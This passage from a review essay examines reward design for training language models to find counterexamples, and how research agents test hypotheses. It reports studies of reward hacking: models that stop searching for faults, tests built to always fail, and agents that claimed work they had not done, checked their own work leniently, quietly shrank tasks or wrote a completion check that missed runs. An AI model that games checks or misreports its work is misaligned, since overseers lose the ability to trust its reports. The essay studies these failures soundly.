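As printed, the sparse reward in the second row depends on whether the witness violates the conclusion but not on whether it meets the assumptions. Against the false claim that every prime is odd, the number 4 would earn the full reward even though it isn't prime, which is the kind of false refutation a checker is supposed to prevent. The actual training code may be stricter than the formula, since the trained model didn't exploit the loophole much. About one in six of its witnesses that violated the conclusion broke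 an assumption, roughly the same share as under partial credit.

The explanation is partly convincing. The first reward clearly discourages abstention, because partial credit gives a model that has no idea how to refute a conjecture at least 0.10 for any answer that parses, while answering NONE earns −0.20. If three responses in a group of four earn 0.35 and the fourth is NONE, training makes NONE less likely.

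According to Zouak and colleagues, the sparse reward moves uncertain responses towards abstention. But a failed witness and NONE both score 0, and the printed formula favours NONE only by penalising expressions that Python can't evaluate. A witness with probability s of getting credit and probability e of being unreadable has an expected reward of s − e, so NONE is better when e is larger than s. After imitation, 18% of the model's answers were unreadable. On the harder conjectures, its chance of success could easily have been below 18%, which would have made abstaining the better choice. With partial credit, abstaining would be better only if the chance of an unreadable answer exceeded at least 30%. This may be why the sparse model learned to abstain, though nobody has tested it.

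The comparison also can't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the first reward includes a separate penalty of 0.30 for answering NONE, which the sparse reward lacks. Either difference could have suppressed abstention. A run with partial credit and no penalty for NONE would help separate the two effects.

### Abstaining in the right places

The sparse model evidently learned something about which statements have counterexamples, although it never saw a true theorem in training. It recognised about 65% of the true theorems by answering NONE. A model could raise that figure by answering NONE more often on all statements, and the sparse model did abstain more. In the same training run, it abstained on 10% of the false conjectures, compared with 2% for the model trained with partial credit. But if it had been abstaining at random, it would have recognised only about 10% of the true theorems.

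This caution still made the sparse model miss some refutations. One theorem is that the simplest equation satisfied by √a + √b has degree four. Zouak and colleagues turned it into a false conjecture by dropping the assumption that a is not a square. The sparse model answered NONE, while the model trained with partial credit chose a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 1 + √2, a solution of the degree-two equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0.

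The recovery is limited evidence for several reasons. The set of 347 theorems contains no false statements, so a model that called everything true would score 100% on the direct question. The sparse reward's lead on that question was also small, and it reversed in one of the four runs. Both models tested had about four billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so larger models may behave differently.

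Whether reinforcement improved the model depends on the scoring rule. The original model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and Zouak and colleagues counted those answers as wrong. Under a looser rule that takes the last "true" or "false" in the text, the original model recognised 86% of the theorems under the training prompt, and the sparse model recognised 69%. The drop to 0% after imitation appears under both rules.

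### Paying for the verdict "correct"

In that study, the model could only offer a counterexample or give up. A model reviewing a program can also declare the program correct, which tests usually can't confirm. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards that verdict anyway.

Their models read short Python functions, half of which contained a planted fault. Calling a function correct always earned a reward of b = 0.3, even when it was faulty, to imitate tests that miss a bug. Calling it faulty earned r if the model supplied an input that exposed the fault, and nothing otherwise. On a faulty function, looking for the fault therefore earns more reward on average when pr > b, where p is the model's chance of finding a valid counterexample. The table shows how one three-billion-parameter model behaved at different values of pr/b.

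| Training | Faulty functions called faulty | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 66% | 80% |
| Ratio 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Ratio 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| Ratio 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Ratio 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Ratio 1.25, faulty functions only | 100% | 0% |

Below a ratio of 1, the model stopped looking for faults. Above about 2, it began to report faults in working programs, even though the reward on a correct function is 0.3 for "correct" and 0 for "faulty" at every ratio. This happened because a training update that makes "faulty" more likely on one function also makes it more likely on others. When the reward for refutations is very high, the updates from faulty functions outweigh those from correct ones. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed the same pattern.

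At 1.25, the share of faulty functions that the model caught fell to 0% within 30 steps but climbed back to 39% by step 100, so judging a run too early can be misleading. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values could differ in another run.

Besides encouraging honesty, checking counterexamples can keep models attempting refutations. In a set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that checked each refutation with one that rewarded refutations at random, with the average reward initially the same. At a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real check recovered from an early slump, while all four given the random reward almost completely stopped offering refutations. The real check rewarded the models for improving, and their success rate rose enough to make honest attempts worthwhile.

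A simple classifier, fitted to the models' internal activations before the training, could still separate provable goals from unprovable ones afterward, even in the models that had stopped reporting that a goal was unprovable. Training had removed the habit of reporting unprovable goals but left much of the skill of distinguishing them, in the sense of habit and skill used for Wason's students.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for refutations at first and reducing it once the model has improved. In their harder set of puzzles, models trained this way still gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of unprovable goals after the reduction. Models trained with the smaller reward from the beginning did so on 20% to 47% by the end of training.

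### Why imitation hurt here and helped elsewhere

Fine-tuning on good examples destroyed the ability of Zouak and colleagues' model to recognise true theorems, yet Jhaveri and colleagues used the same technique to make models better at the number game. One difference is that each number-game example ended with three numbers to test, and the program's reply could support or refute the current guess. A model can't make a false refutation by proposing a test. In Zouak and colleagues' data, every example ended with a counterexample, so the model also learned that the statement it is given is always false.

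Imitation doesn't have to cause this problem. Before reinforcement, Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned their models on both correct and faulty functions, and the resulting model recognised 80% of the correct functions and 66% of the faulty ones. Reinforcement doesn't prevent the problem, though. In the last row of the table above, the model trained only on faulty functions and within 30 steps no longer recognised any correct ones. The average reward in that run was higher for refutations than for the verdict "correct". Zouak and colleagues' sparse reward also used only false statements, but it didn't penalise the answer NONE, and recognition recovered. The hallucination tax that Song, Shi and Zhao measured is the opposite problem, in which a model trained only on solvable problems mostly stopped declining unanswerable ones.

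The simplest precaution is probably to include true theorems, with NONE as the right answer, among the examples the model imitates. Zouak and colleagues deliberately left them out and acknowledge that adding them would make the collapse disappear.

Some harm may also have gone undetected in the number game, because a student that had become too ready to abandon correct rules would have scored the same. Nobody tested how many true statements those students would reject.

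### Rewards for writing tests

When the claim is "this program works", the model can write a test instead of a single counterexample. The test can be wrong too, so the reward has to account for errors in both the test and the program. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji et al., 2025) trained models to write a test harness, code that generates inputs, runs the program and checks its outputs, much like a property-based test.

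The obvious way to cheat is to write a check that always fails, which would flag working programs as well as faulty ones. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each test on both a correct solution and the faulty program. The model received a reward of 1 if the correct solution passed and the faulty program failed. It received 0.1 if the check gave the wrong result for either program but the inputs were valid and made the two programs give different outputs, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the partial credit in Zouak and colleagues' reward, this 0.1 requires an input that exposes the fault.

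Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on successful tests written by a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. In the table, an invalid test is one that the correct solution fails, so in practice it would produce a false refutation.

| Source of the programs | Invalid tests after imitation | Invalid tests after reinforcement | Bugs exposed after imitation | Bugs exposed after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
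| MBPP+ | 17.7% | 13.0% | 62.9% | 74.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 23.7% | 9.5% | 42.1% | 69.9% |
| Codeforces | 46.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% | 74.4% |

Here too, reinforcement reduced the number of invalid tests that remained after imitation. The imitated examples were all valid, but a model can copy the form of a valid test and still get the details wrong, and only the reward penalized those errors. The improvement was smaller on Codeforces programs written by a stronger model that had not contributed to the training data. On those programs, 26.8% of the tests were still invalid. Every program tested was faulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would avoid reporting a fault in a working program.

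#### Training the coder and the tester together

A fixed collection of faulty programs becomes less useful as the model improves and starts making different mistakes. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write both programs and tests, so that the model can practise on its own recent errors.

In Xu and colleagues' system, a test is an input with its expected output. Rewarding the model whenever the correct solution produces that output lets it succeed with trivial tests, such as checking that a sorting program turns [1] into [1]. If the test must also make a wrong program fail, a weak model almost never earns the reward and has little to learn from. They therefore used the first reward until about 75% of the tests were right, then switched to the second. They also gave no reward for tests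 copied from the examples in the problem description, since copying would have been even easier than writing trivial tests.

The training improved the model's programs as well as its tests. On LiveCodeBench, a model with seven billion parameters solved 28.6% of problems before training and 37.0% after. When the trained model wrote 32 programs per problem and used its own tests to choose one, it solved 48.8%. Fine-tuning the same original model to imitate a larger model's correct programs and bug-exposing tests also helped, but less. That model solved 32.1% of problems, or 44.7% when it chose among 32 programs.

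*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CURE, which uses one formula to reward unit tests for being correct and for catching wrong programs. A correct test earns more the more wrong programs it catches. It earns 0.7 if 30% of wrong programs pass and nothing if they all pass, so trivial tests go unrewarded from the start. An incorrect test loses points for every wrong program that passes it. This penalty matters when one model writes both the programs and the tests, because it may misread the problem the same way twice and write a wrong test that its own wrong program passes.

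The model that writes code also needs to be protected from wrong tests. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch bugs in a second model's code, and the second model learns to pass them. If a test is wrong, a program may have to be wrong to pass it. Xu and colleagues avoid this by scoring programs only on the tests that came with each problem.

### Paying for the attempt

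All of these rewards depend on results, so a model that searches carefully and finds nothing earns no more than one that didn't look. If the aim is a habit of searching, it seems natural to reward the search itself. None of the systems described here does that directly. The closest is Arbiter, which Deng, Li and colleagues trained to accept or reject programs from programming contests (*Beyond the Verdict*, 2026).

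Arbiter can run its own tests before deciding whether a program is correct, and if it rejects the program, it usually has to submit code that generates a failing input. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could score well by rejecting most of them without examining them. Training with this reward raised the model's score and reduced the average number of times it ran code from 4.9 to less than one, while its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

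Under the final reward, a model that rejects a faulty program earns 0.05 for the verdict, 0.05 if its input generator runs, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the input breaks the program, and 0.05 for naming the right kind of failure. Correctly accepting a program earns 1. With this reward, the share of faulty programs for which the model found a working counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

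The 0.15 for a legal input from a working generator effectively rewards trying. It has to be small because the shortest legal input takes almost no effort to write and provides no information about the program. A model that rejects everything and prints that input would receive 0.20 on each faulty program. If the reward for a legal input were 0.80 instead, the model would have little reason to look for a real fault. Rewarding the number or length of tests has the same weakness. Models could write more of the print statements that Chen and colleagues found in agents' tests, or checks that can never fail, like the one in Maaz and colleagues' Easter report.

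Arbiter's reward can still favor accepting doubtful programs. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of breaking a program if it is faulty. Rejecting the program then earns about 0.52 if it is faulty, and presumably little or nothing if it is correct, while accepting it earns 1 if it is correct. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by accepting any program to which it assigns more than about a 34% chance of being correct. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each wrongly accepted program, which would raise that threshold to about 50%. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. But the model also rejected 37% of correct programs, up from 23%, and they decided against the penalty.

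Measures that save computation can also discourage a model from attempting a disproof. When Deng and colleagues penalised long responses throughout training, the typical number of steps per program fell from ten to seven, and the model broke slightly fewer programs. They eventually switched the penalty on and off.

A developer could reward a search that finds nothing if there were other evidence that the search was good. For programs, mutation testing could provide that evidence. The developer would plant faults in the program and reward the model for each one its tests catch, provided that the unaltered program passes. This would reward careful tests even when the original program has no bugs, without rewarding empty ones.

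## Claims that no program can check

The rewards described so far depend on a program that can confirm a counterexample, but for many claims no such program exists. Take the claim that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. One cheerful person with low vitamin D doesn't refute it, because the claim is about averages. Even a survey that shows no link may not refute it, since the sample may have been too small. A single case can refute a claim about a concept, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", but only if people agree that the case is genuine. Refuting claims like these takes judgement, so a model can more easily explain away a bad result, and a refutation is harder to reward.

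### What research agents do with evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly require following a procedure correctly. Others require forming and testing hypotheses. In one, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a simulated sample by adding reagents, heating it and watching for changes.

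Suppose that adding chloride to a sample produces a white solid, which is consistent with silver or lead. Heating would help to tell them apart, because lead chloride dissolves in hot water and silver chloride doesn't. An agent that reports silver without heating the sample hasn't tested its hypothesis, while one that sees the solid dissolve and still reports silver has ignored its own evidence.

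To find out how often this happens, the researchers sampled traces, the written records of what the agents thought and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, belief updates or commitments, then linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicts. On 25 traces that people also labelled, the model agreed with the human labellers 95.7% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 92.6%.

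| What happened in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| The agent left a hypothesis untested | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because of a refutation | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These are shares of traces, so the second row doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their results. The 26% is also hard to interpret, because in some runs nothing can have contradicted the agent's beliefs. A better measure would be the share of refuted hypotheses that agents gave up. Agents ignored evidence in a smaller share of traces where evidence mattered most, 60% on the hypothesis-testing tasks compared with 82% on the procedural ones, but 60% is still bad.

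Changing the model affected task success far more than changing the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The study compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. The models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

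Those percentages are about task success. Ríos-García and colleagues draw the same conclusion about how agents treat evidence, but I don't think they have shown this, because the traces they labelled for it all came from one scaffold. Both scaffolds were also general-purpose, and a scaffold built to make agents test their hypotheses might matter more.

The researchers also started agents with steps from an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two steps raised the success rate. On tasks such as identifying ions, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds won't fix the problem and that developers need to train the reasoning itself.

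### Checks that agents set for themselves

Those three models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues collected 15 ideas for follow-up research from scientists, nearly all of whom had worked at US national laboratories. Each of nine agents then tried to carry out every idea and write a paper about it. None of the 135 submissions met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with the agent's own records.

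The researchers read the records of 64 randomly chosen submissions. They give the total number of submissions here as 105, although nine agents and 15 ideas make 135. In 58 of the 64, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on without trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced the task with a smaller one without saying so.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four kinds of model at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" even though four planned runs were missing. Tests that an agent derives from the code under test have the same weakness.

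The newest models are less likely to claim they completed work that they didn't do. Claude Opus 5 made such false claims in 11 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 in two and GPT-6 Astra in one. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own score may be biased, but that doesn't explain the improvement between the two Claude models.

After accepting a refutation, an agent still has to find something else to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to come up with new approaches once experiments had falsified those hypotheses. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), based on 800 runs, attributes agents' failures to the lack of a loop in which an agent compares what it produced with what it found and acts on any mismatch.

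### POPPER, step by step

One remedy is for the system around the model to organise the testing. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, which puts a hypothesis through a series of statistical tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect (the null hypothesis).

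One of their examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER works as follows:

1. An agent derives a testable implication. If ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, for instance, its activity shouldn't rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 genes across the body's tissues. The agent sees only descriptions of the available data, so it can't choose a test because it already knows the result.
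2. A language model scores how relevant the test is, and the system discards tests with low scores.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis, which gives a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.
5. It multiplies the e-values obtained so far. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false positive, it stops and accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five in the main experiments.

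POPPER converts a p-value to an e-value with the formula e = κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The figures published for ZAP70 fit κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 0.5/√p. Suppose α is 0.1, so the product of the e-values has to reach 10. A first test with p = 0.04 gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a second with p = 0.01 gives 0.5/0.1 = 5. The product is 12.5, so POPPER stops and accepts the hypothesis. A single test would have needed a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

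The multiplication works like a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and keeps staking everything they have on fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, no matter how they decide when to stop. An agent can therefore look at each result before deciding whether to run another test. Doing this would invalidate many ordinary methods. When Huang and colleagues combined the p-values with a standard method instead, the system accepted 17% to 31% of false hypotheses, depending on the dataset. With e-values, it accepted 8% to 10% of false hypotheses, close to the intended 10%, and 58% to 64% of true ones.

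These results depend on the models' judgement. Without the relevance check in step 2, the system accepted 34% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. With the check but a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78%. Nine computational biologists who tried a sample of the same tasks performed about as well as POPPER and took nearly ten times as long. The comparison covered only 18 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference in performance.

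#### Which hypothesis it tries to refute

Despite its name, POPPER is designed to refute the null hypothesis rather than the hypothesis it is given, and every success counts in favour of the original claim. The prompt calls for tests that would be strong evidence for the main hypothesis. An attempt to disprove the claim that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 would instead identify something that must be true if the claim is true, and reject the claim if that turned out to be false.

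In the ZAP70 run, the first test looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and got a p-value of 1.0. This halved the product from 1 to 0.5, the largest reduction a single test can cause with this conversion. A second test, with p = 0.0088, raised the product to 2.67. A third failed to run and seems to have halved it again. A fourth, with p = 0.00047, raised it to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. Evidence against a hypothesis can delay its acceptance but can't show that it is false. If the tests run out before the product reaches the target, POPPER is prompted to call the hypothesis false, although it has only found a lack of support.

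Step 1 is also less reliable than it looks. Two genes may be active in the same tissues because immune cells use both, without one regulating the other. In that case, rejecting "no correlation" doesn't justify rejecting "no regulation". The measured error rates can't reflect this problem, because Huang and colleagues created their false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data. Shuffling destroys all the correlations between those columns and the rest, including the misleading ones that would lead to wrong conclusions in practice.

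Huang and colleagues also warn that a low error rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted hypotheses are true. Suppose a model generates 1,000 hypotheses about interleukin-2 and 100 of them are true. At the measured rates, POPPER would accept 58 of the true ones and about 74 of the false ones, so more than half of the hypotheses it accepted would be false.

### Training a model to choose the right test

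Huang and colleagues classified 128 of POPPER's failures and found that the most common problem, present in 36% of them, was a misinterpreted p-value. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this kind of analysis better. In one example, the question is whether tumour samples with more mutations are also purer, meaning that they contain a larger share of cancer cells. A few extreme samples make it look as if there is a strong link. GPT-5.4 identified those samples but still used a method that is sensitive to extreme values, and it reported a link that does not appear with a rank-based method.

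No program can check whether a claim about real tumours is true, but a developer can simulate a dataset, run the appropriate analysis on it and keep the result as an answer key. Miao and colleagues made 8,642 tasks this way, including some with no effect to find. They first trained their model to imitate 3,851 successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

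Nine tenths of the reward depends on how close the model's p-value is to the one in the key, and a tenth on whether its conclusion is right. Suppose the p-value in the key is 0.04, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Under the published formula, a model that reports 0.20 and wrongly finds no effect earns about 0.42, while one that reports 0.0001 and rightly finds an effect earns about 0.24. This weighting makes sense because there are only two possible conclusions, so a model can easily reach the right one with a bad analysis, whereas an accurate p-value is much harder to get by luck.

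On 222 hard tasks based on real research data, training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's share of correct conclusions from 37.5% to 63.4%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-5.4. Imitation alone lowered the share slightly, to 33.5%. But random guessing would get about half of these tasks right, and the original model scored lower largely because many of its attempts failed before reaching an answer.

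In one run through all 425 tasks, easy and hard, such breakdowns fell from 185 to 36. Among the attempts that didn't break down, the share with both the right conclusion and an accurate p-value rose only from 52% to 55%. The trained model was probably finishing harder tasks, so that rise understates what it learned. It also chose the wrong method less often (29 times, down from 50). But much of the headline gain comes from finishing more of the analyses.

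### A register of hypotheses

POPPER and Fisher-R1 deal with one hypothesis at a time. A research agent usually has several, and may lose track of what it believed and why. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that makes the agent enter each hypothesis in a permanent register with its probability of being true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a calculation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

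In one task, the agent had to explain which arrangement of atoms a simulation favoured in a family of crystals. It gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered this to 0.14 after testing, and marked the explanation as refuted. It started a revised version at 0.58 and refuted that too. It initially doubted another explanation, giving it a probability of 0.45, but later raised this to 0.83 and included the explanation in its final answer.

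Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs of this agent with three runs of an ordinary planning agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The contrast is partly built in, because a change to a recorded probability counted as an update and the planning agent had nowhere to record probabilities. The experiment does show that a capable model will follow the protocol. Weaker models struggled, and GPT-5.4 mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved.

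Nobody has tested whether the protocol makes an agent's conclusions more accurate. The agent sets its own probabilities and vouches for its own evidence, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* were most lenient when checking their own work. Across all three tasks, the agent overturned no hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them severely enough. They suggest having a separate agent audit the evidence, which is possible because the register records every change of belief.

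### The falsification-first proposal

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that when an agent helps produce a claim from existing data, the claim should be published only with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that did the analysis should also look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the result. Journals could require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to set their own agents on it. Scientists have long known they should try to refute their own claims, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. If agents cut the time needed for analysis to almost nothing, they do the same for attempts at refutation.

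Fa and Culjak tested whether agents could reach different conclusions from the same data, but not whether the standard would reduce the number of false claims. They gave two agents the same US health survey, and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no such link. Both succeeded. The first reported that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with 0.045 fewer points on a 27-point depression scale. The second reported 0.005 more points, which was not significantly different from zero.

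The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.050 fewer points to 0.060 more, which includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link that the first agent found. The prompts also suggested different methods, and the second agent's prompt included an instruction to ignore the survey's sampling design in its main analysis. The demonstration therefore shows that agents will produce a particular result when prompted to, which is worrying, but not that they do so by default.

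*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a broader experiment in which agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same data in four fields, including public health and psychology. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions, even though their instructions described a belief and not a result to aim for.

This flexibility is also a problem for the proposal. An agent told to break a true claim can look for an analysis that makes the effect disappear, as the second vitamin D agent effectively did. Without a rule about which failed checks count, a falsification-first standard could produce false refutations as easily as the present system produces false discoveries. To guard against this, researchers could choose the checks before anyone sees the results. They could also run many defensible analyses and report the full range of results, and *Many AI Analysts,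 One Dataset* (2026) suggests agents could make this routine.

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that their standard is feasible. But its tests target the null hypothesis, so POPPER mostly shows that agents can run a series of tests. Fa and Culjak also point out that POPPER has only reanalysed existing databases. They think agents should design new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations, because more analysis of the same data often can't.

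### Counterexamples to definitions

Testing a conceptual claim requires no data, so a model can propose counterexamples as fast as it can write. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) adapted a pastime of philosophy students. One model proposes a counterexample to a definition, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. They used 20 concepts, including friend, game and lying, each with a simple starting definition.

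The first rounds can be useful. A model challenged the definition "a game is an activity done for fun" with the example of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Everyone who judged this example accepted it, because poker is still a game. Other counterexamples were poor. When a definition of a neighbour required "close proximity", a model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour may live two miles away. The judges rejected this because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

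In chains of 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted as valid fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions turned into lists of special cases, often added in response to objections that weren't sound. Letting the models see earlier rounds didn't help. Drucker and Mahowald didn't compare the models with human players, who might also run out of good counterexamples after a few rounds.

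Training this skill would require someone or something to judge the counterexamples. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples written by Opus and accepted 32% on average. Opus accepted 60% of the same set, including a children's make-believe game with no fixed rules, which four of the five people said was not a game. Accepting that counterexample would mean widening a definition that most of the raters thought was right.

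The people often disagreed with one another too, so nobody can say exactly how many of Opus's verdicts were wrong. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a person and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the person did not. By these figures, people agreed with about 47% of Opus's acceptances and about 90% of its rejections. Rewarding a model whenever Opus accepted its counterexample would therefore encourage a lot of false refutations. Opus's rejections are more reliable, so a developer could use Drucker and Mahowald's judge to discard bad counterexamples and have people review the rest.

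## What the habit costs, and how to judge whether it is worth having

A model that looks for counterexamples will reject some true claims by mistake, and it uses computation on every claim it examines. Developers can estimate both the mistaken rejections and the computation. Whether the habit is worth having also depends on how many of the claims it examines are false, which the model doesn't determine.

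### A thousand claims

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and refutes 60% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It makes 60 correct refutations and 45 wrong ones, so only 57% of its refutations are correct. If 500 of the claims were false, the same model would make 300 correct refutations and 25 wrong ones, and 92% would be correct. If only 10 were false, 11% would be correct.

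The check still helps somewhat when 10% of the claims are false. A user who accepts all of 1,000 claims without the check accepts 100 false ones. The check reduces this to 40 false claims among 895 accepted, or 4.5%, but it also rejects 45 true claims.

Let π be the share of claims that are false, s the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of true claims that it refutes. If catching a false claim is worth B, losing a true one costs C, and each search costs K, the average gain per claim is

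πsB − (1 − π)fC − K

If B and C are equal and we ignore the computation it uses, the check does more good than harm whenever π is above f/(s + f), which is 7.7% here. If losing a true claim does twice as much harm as catching a false one does good, the threshold rises to about 14%, and the same check would do more harm than good on the 1,000 claims.

A program that checks each counterexample would remove most false refutations. The model may have rejected some of the 60 false claims for a bad reason, so suppose that only 50 of its counterexamples are valid. A perfect checker would leave 50 correct refutations and no false ones. If the checker wrongly passed one in 50 invalid counterexamples, about one false refutation would remain, and 98% of the refutations would be correct. But the checker can test only the claim as written, so it would not have stopped the false report about LookupDict,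 where the agent had the wrong property in mind.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for code review. When a model rejects a program, it also writes a corrected version, and the system runs both on the same tests. The rejection counts for little if the original program passes every test.

With a reliable checker, a search is worth running when πsB is greater than K. Suppose a search costs $6 per module, the price Maaz and colleagues paid, and has a 60% chance of finding a fault if there is one. If an undetected fault costs $1,000, the search pays when more than 1% of modules have such a fault. If it costs $20, more than half of them would need to have one, so the developer should usually skip the search. Skipping it also makes sense when nobody can check the refutation and false claims are rarer than the threshold, or when a later step, such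 as a cheap attempt at a formal proof, would expose the error anyway.

### Saving computation by checking less

Much of the evidence on the computation that checking uses comes from researchers who tried to make models check less. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied passages in which a model rechecks and confirms earlier work, often a step that was already correct. Many of these passages begin with "Wait", and the model tends to give that word a lower probability there than at the start of other reflections. Liu and colleagues therefore blocked the word whenever its probability fell below a threshold.

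Suppression shortened the answers of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, while average accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. The best threshold differed between models, and the researchers seem to have chosen it using the same test results, so a developer should expect a slightly smaller benefit. They also added suppression to a training scheme that already rewarded short correct answers. The scheme alone cut a small model's output by 40% and raised its accuracy from 63.2% to 66.6%. Adding suppression brought the total cut to 50%, with accuracy at 65.7%.

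Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, cut rechecks more selectively. They collected 10,000 past rechecks and recorded whether each had found an error. When the model starts a new recheck, their system looks up the 30 most similar ones. If more than 80% of those found no error, it inserts a sentence telling the model to move on.

| Model | Suppressing every recheck: accuracy | Tokens | Suppressing selectively: accuracy | Tokens |
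|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

The rechecks that selective suppression kept and full suppression removed accounted for 3% to 4% of the tokens and about two points of accuracy. Evidently, a few of the checks produced most of the accuracy gain. The paper's headline figure, a 20.3% reduction in tokens, comes from full suppression on one set of problems, where selective suppression cut tokens by 16.8%.

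Stopping rules end the reasoning altogether. Kang and colleagues used 24.5% fewer tokens by stopping after a few candidate answers, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. PUMA, the method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), prompts the model for a trial answer once a step looks redundant. It ends the reasoning only if that answer is stable and the model is confident in it.

Such rules don't transfer well across models and tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on five models in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, and none was best everywhere. On mathematics and science, one rule, PUMA, lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 79.9% for gpt-oss-20b, but from 80.2% to 65.1% for Qwen3.5-4B. On programming and factual questions, the rules saved little reasoning unless they also lowered accuracy. With some of them, Qwen3.5-4B did worse on the factual questions than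 when it answered with no reasoning at all. Even when an answer was correct, the remaining reasoning often supported it less well, according to a language-model judge.

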